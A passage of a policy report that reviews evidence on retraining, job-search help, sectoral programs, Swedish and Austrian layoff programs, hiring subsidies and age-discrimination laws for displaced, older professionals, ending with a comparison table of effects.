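| 58 | 7 | $12,900 | $2,900 |
| 60 | 5 | $9,400 | −$600 |

The 50-year-old would need a raise of about $3,900 a year to gain as much as the 30-year-old. Older professionals also tend to give up more pay while they study. If the course cost $20,000, the 50-year-old would still gain $5,700, but the 58-year-old would lose about $7,100.

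People seem to respond to these incentives. Compared with displaced men aged 55 to 60, those in their early twenties were 19 percentage points more likely to complete a course, and those aged 50 to 54 were only 2 points more likely, after adjustment for schooling, earlier pay and other differences.

Older students gained as much as younger ones. But if older people enroll only when they expect an unusually large raise, the older students should have gained more. The typical older person who stayed away might therefore have gained less from enrolling. For this reason, Jacobson and colleagues warn that bigger subsidies would mostly attract people with less to gain.

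Most public programs are also far too small to make up for a long-run loss. At a 7 percent return, typical of ordinary schooling, raising someone's pay by $5,000 a year takes an investment of about $70,000. That covers about 20 months of training, with $30,000 in direct costs and $40,000 in lost pay. The typical program invested about a tenth as much. At the same return, closing the analyst's $25,000 gap would take over $350,000, so a short course can at best recover a small part of it.

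### Retraining after trade layoffs

The US trade program behind wage insurance mainly offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, estimated its effect by using differences in how often government investigators approved layoffs for the program. Cases were assigned to investigators almost at random, so workers with lenient investigators should otherwise resemble those with strict ones. This makes the study stronger than one comparing people who chose to retrain with people who didn't.

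Hyman followed about 300,000 displaced workers in Census records. Those who got help with retraining gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who didn't. Higher wages accounted for a third of the gain, and more time in work for most of the rest. The yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the ten years, when both groups earned the same.

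Hyman thinks the gains faded because the training taught skills that soon went out of date. Most of the courses were vocational and shorter than a college program, and the gains faded only in states where training was brief. The fading should matter less to a 55-year-old than to a 35-year-old, because the older worker may retire before the gains end. But the $50,000 is an average for all ages, and older workers may have gained less.

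The program's training cost about $10,000 a year for two years, and the extra unemployment benefits cost about $15,000 a year. Hyman estimates the return at between 0 and 9.1 percent a year and regards this as a lower bound. Most of the workers came from manufacturing, so the study can't show what the same spending would do for an accountant.

An earlier evaluation by Schochet and colleagues (2012) found little benefit. It compared participants with similar people who claimed only ordinary unemployment benefits. However, it covered people laid off just before the 2008 recession, and many of them finished training when few employers were hiring.

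### A randomized test of training and staff help

Randomly choosing who gets help avoids the problem of self-selection. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, by the policy research firm Mathematica, reports a national experiment on the main US programs for displaced workers and other job seekers. Mathematica enrolled people in 28 randomly selected areas between November 2011 and April 2013 and randomly assigned them to three groups. For 15 months, one group could use only basic services, such as a room with computers and job listings. The second could also get help from staff, including advice on careers and training. The third could get all of this and apply for money for training.

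Help from staff seems to have raised earnings. People who could get it received only 27 more minutes of individual help, on average, than people who couldn't, but they also attended more workshops and earned more credentials. In surveys, they reported earning about $7,100 more over 30 months, a gain of 20 percent. Employers' records show a gain of $3,300 over 36 months, or 7 percent. The records cover everyone in the experiment and don't rely on memory, so their smaller figure is probably more reliable. The gain in the records shrank to almost nothing in the third year.

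In one experiment, offering people money for training did not raise their earnings within 30 months. This was a weak test of training itself, because many people without the offer found courses elsewhere. Half of those offered the money enrolled in training, compared with 41 percent of those who could get only staff help. Even if training raised each trainee's earnings by 10 percent, this 9-point difference would raise the group's average by only 0.9 percent, too little for the experiment to detect. A more informative result is that only 41 percent of people who were offered the money and trained for a specific occupation found a job in it.

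Among displaced workers in the experiment, 22 percent were 51 or older and about 18 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. They had earned an average of under $16 an hour in their last jobs. In the surveys, displaced workers gained about as much from staff help as other job seekers did. According to employers' records, however, displaced workers with access to the help earned about $400 less in the final quarter than those without access. That difference was not statistically significant, but it makes a lasting benefit for displaced workers doubtful.

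Older experiments also tested help with job search, such as workshops and practice interviews. According to Jacobson and colleagues, a program in Washington, DC, raised earnings by about 10 percent, but a similar one in Florida did not raise them at all. Where such help works, it typically raises short-term earnings by 3 to 5 percent. In a 1990 review, the economist Duane Leigh concluded that job-search help was about as effective as retraining and cost much less. Cash bonuses for finding a job quickly had effects of similar size that also varied by state.

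Job-search help looks like a sensible first step for displaced professionals in their fifties. It takes little time, so the number of working years they have left hardly matters. But it helps people compete for existing jobs, so if every bank in a city is cutting analysts, it mostly changes which analyst gets the next opening.

### Training tied to an industry

Training has worked best when it prepared people for specific jobs that local employers wanted to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomized evaluations of such programs. The programs worked closely with employers in fields such as health care, information technology and manufacturing. They screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, taught them the job and how to behave at work, and helped them find and keep a position.

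In four evaluations, participants earned 14 to 38 percent more in the year after training than similar applicants turned away by lottery. Three of the evaluations followed people for five to eleven years, and the gain was still 12 to 34 percent at the end. The programs raised earnings mainly by moving people into better-paid work. In one of the four, WorkAdvance, training more than doubled the share working in the targeted industries two years later. One of WorkAdvance's four sites, which trained people for environmental cleanup, had little effect.

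Katz and colleagues think these programs provide training that employers don't. A firm has little reason to pay for training when a competitor could then hire the worker away, and a recognized certificate helps people whom employers would otherwise overlook.

These results are strong evidence about low-income adults without degrees. The program with the largest gains took only people aged 18 to 24. For an analyst who used to earn $100,000, the jobs available after a 15-week course usually pay less than the one they lost. Choosing a field that is hiring, training for a job employers have described, and getting an introduction might still help. But this approach depends on demand for the work, and information technology, where one of the best programs placed its graduates, now includes some of the occupations most exposed to AI.

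### Help that starts with the layoff

Most public programs help people only once they are unemployed and ask for it. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a think-tank report that applies those lessons to AI, lists speed as one of its three principles. Sweden and Austria have models in which the layoff itself triggers help.

Swedish employers and unions began setting up job security councils through collective agreements in the 1970s. Employers fund the main council for white-collar workers in private firms through a payroll charge. When a member firm lays someone off, an adviser can help them look for work during their notice period. This fits the finding that Swedish white-collar workers search more effectively before they leave their jobs.

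Of the programs described here, the councils come closest to serving displaced professionals, but the evidence that they raise earnings is weak. Many of their clients found work, but skilled workers in a strong job market would often have done so anyway. The workers in the Swedish study of notice were still earning about a quarter less after two years, although many of them could presumably turn to a council. The councils may have reduced the losses, but the losses clearly remained large.

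The Austrian Steel Foundation began in the late 1980s, when the state-owned steel industry was cutting thousands of jobs. It combined career guidance with long training courses, and the steel firms, the unemployment system and the workers who kept their jobs shared the cost. The economist Rudolf Winter-Ebmer found that, for up to five years after leaving the program, participants had considerably higher wages and were more likely to have a job than comparable workers. The benefits exceeded the costs. This is moderate evidence because workers chose whether to join, and the most motivated may have been the most likely to do so. It also comes from one industry, and mostly from industrial workers.

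### Paying employers to hire older workers

Training does little for someone whom employers reject because of age. A subsidy instead makes older applicants cheaper to hire, but the United States has made little use of this approach. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), only one federal program at the time tried to raise employers' demand for older workers. That program, the Senior Community Service Employment Program, pays for part-time community work for low-income people aged 55 or over and was never meant for displaced professionals.

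The main problem with hiring subsidies is that employers also collect them for people they would have hired anyway. Suppose a government pays $10,000 for each of 1,000 hires of people over 50, and employers would have made 900 of those hires without the money. The program costs $10 million and adds 100 hires, or $100,000 for each one. The cost per new job may be higher if some of those 100 people took jobs that other applicants would have got.

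Bernhard Boockmann and colleagues studied German subsidies for hiring unemployed people aged 50 or over by comparing hiring before and after the age rules changed. They found a consistent effect on employment only for women in eastern Germany. For everyone else, the subsidies mostly paid for hires that would have happened anyway. Kristiina Huttunen and colleagues studied a Finnish subsidy for employers of low-paid workers over 54 and found no effect on the employment rate. Both studies used sudden differences in who qualified, so they are fairly strong evidence, but the Finnish scheme excluded well-paid professionals.

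A hiring subsidy might do more if it went only to the long-term unemployed, because employers would have hired fewer of them without it. But it would then reach a displaced analyst only after the most useful months of the job search had passed.

### Do stronger age-discrimination laws help?

Hiring rules cost the government little. In experiments, employers have often favored younger applicants. Neumark, Burn and colleagues (2019), in *Do State Laws Protecting Older Workers from Discrimination Reduce Age Discrimination*, tested whether employers do this less in states with tougher age-discrimination laws. They sent 14,428 fictitious applications, from applicants aged 29 to 31 or 64 to 66, for 3,607 retail sales jobs in all 50 states.

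| Callback rate | Age 29–31 | Age 64–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 23.1% | 17.0% |
| Women | 25.5% | 17.5% |

Federal law does not let victims of age discrimination claim damages for distress or punitive damages, but in 2016 the laws of 29 states did. Where only the federal rules applied, the gap in callbacks between younger and older men was 5.7 percentage points. In the 29 states, it was 3.4 to 3.9 points smaller. The gap for women was 2.7 points smaller in those states, though this estimate was only marginally significant. Extending the law to firms with fewer than ten workers made no clear difference.

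These results depend on how the economists weighted the data. Seattle's share of the applications was about four times its share of retail jobs, and New York's was far too small, so the main estimates use weights to correct for this. When the economists gave each city equal weight, or used no weights, the effect of larger damages was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The effect also disappeared when they allowed for the Heckman critique, that older applicants may vary more in ways a CV doesn't show. In that version, tougher disability laws seemed to help older women instead.

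The states had also had these laws for decades, so the study compares different places rather than the same place before and after a change in the law. An earlier study by Neumark and Song gives some support, finding that laws allowing larger damages raised employment among people whom Social Security reforms had encouraged to work past 65.

Critics worry that age-discrimination laws could backfire. Rejected applicants rarely sue, because it is hard to find others the firm turned down and because one rejection costs them little. A dismissed worker can lose years of pay, so dismissals are easier to litigate. A firm that expects a lawsuit if it dismisses a 62-year-old may prefer not to hire one. The economists Oyer and Schaefer found signs of this after the Civil Rights Act of 1991, when employers hired fewer people from groups whose protection the law had strengthened.

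Neumark and colleagues found no sign that age discrimination laws discouraged hiring, whichever weights they used, and this was their clearest result. It may not hold for professionals, because a finance director dismissed at 62 could claim far more lost pay than a retail worker, which gives employers more reason to be wary of hiring older professionals. No experiment of this kind covers senior jobs.

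### The measures compared

The estimates come from different countries and groups, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable.

| Measure | Age group studied | Effect | How long it lasted | Professionals included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of community college, Washington State | 35 and over | Earnings up about 8% for men and 10% for women | No sign of fading in 14 years of data | Some, but not studied separately |
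| Retraining with longer benefits, US trade program | All ages | About $50,000 more over ten years | Yearly gain gone after ten years | Few |
| Staff help at US job centers | Adults; 22% of displaced participants were 51 or over | Earnings up 7% to 20% | About two years in employers' records | About 18% of displaced participants had a degree |
| Offer of money for training, same US centers | Same | No clear gain | Follow-up of about three years | Same |
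| Training tied to an industry, US | Mostly low-income adults; one program took ages 18 to 24 | Earnings up 14% to 38% in the following year | Five to eleven years | Few |
| Job security councils, Sweden | All ages | Unclear without a comparison group | Unknown | Yes, white-collar workers |
| Steel Foundation, Austria | Displaced steelworkers | Higher wages and employment | Up to five years | Few |
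| Hiring subsidies, Germany | 50 and over | Little, except for women in the east | Not established | Not studied separately |
| Larger damages for age discrimination, US states | 64 to 66, against 29 to 31 | Callback gap 3 to 4 points smaller, but not in every version | One round of applications in 2016 | No, retail sales only |
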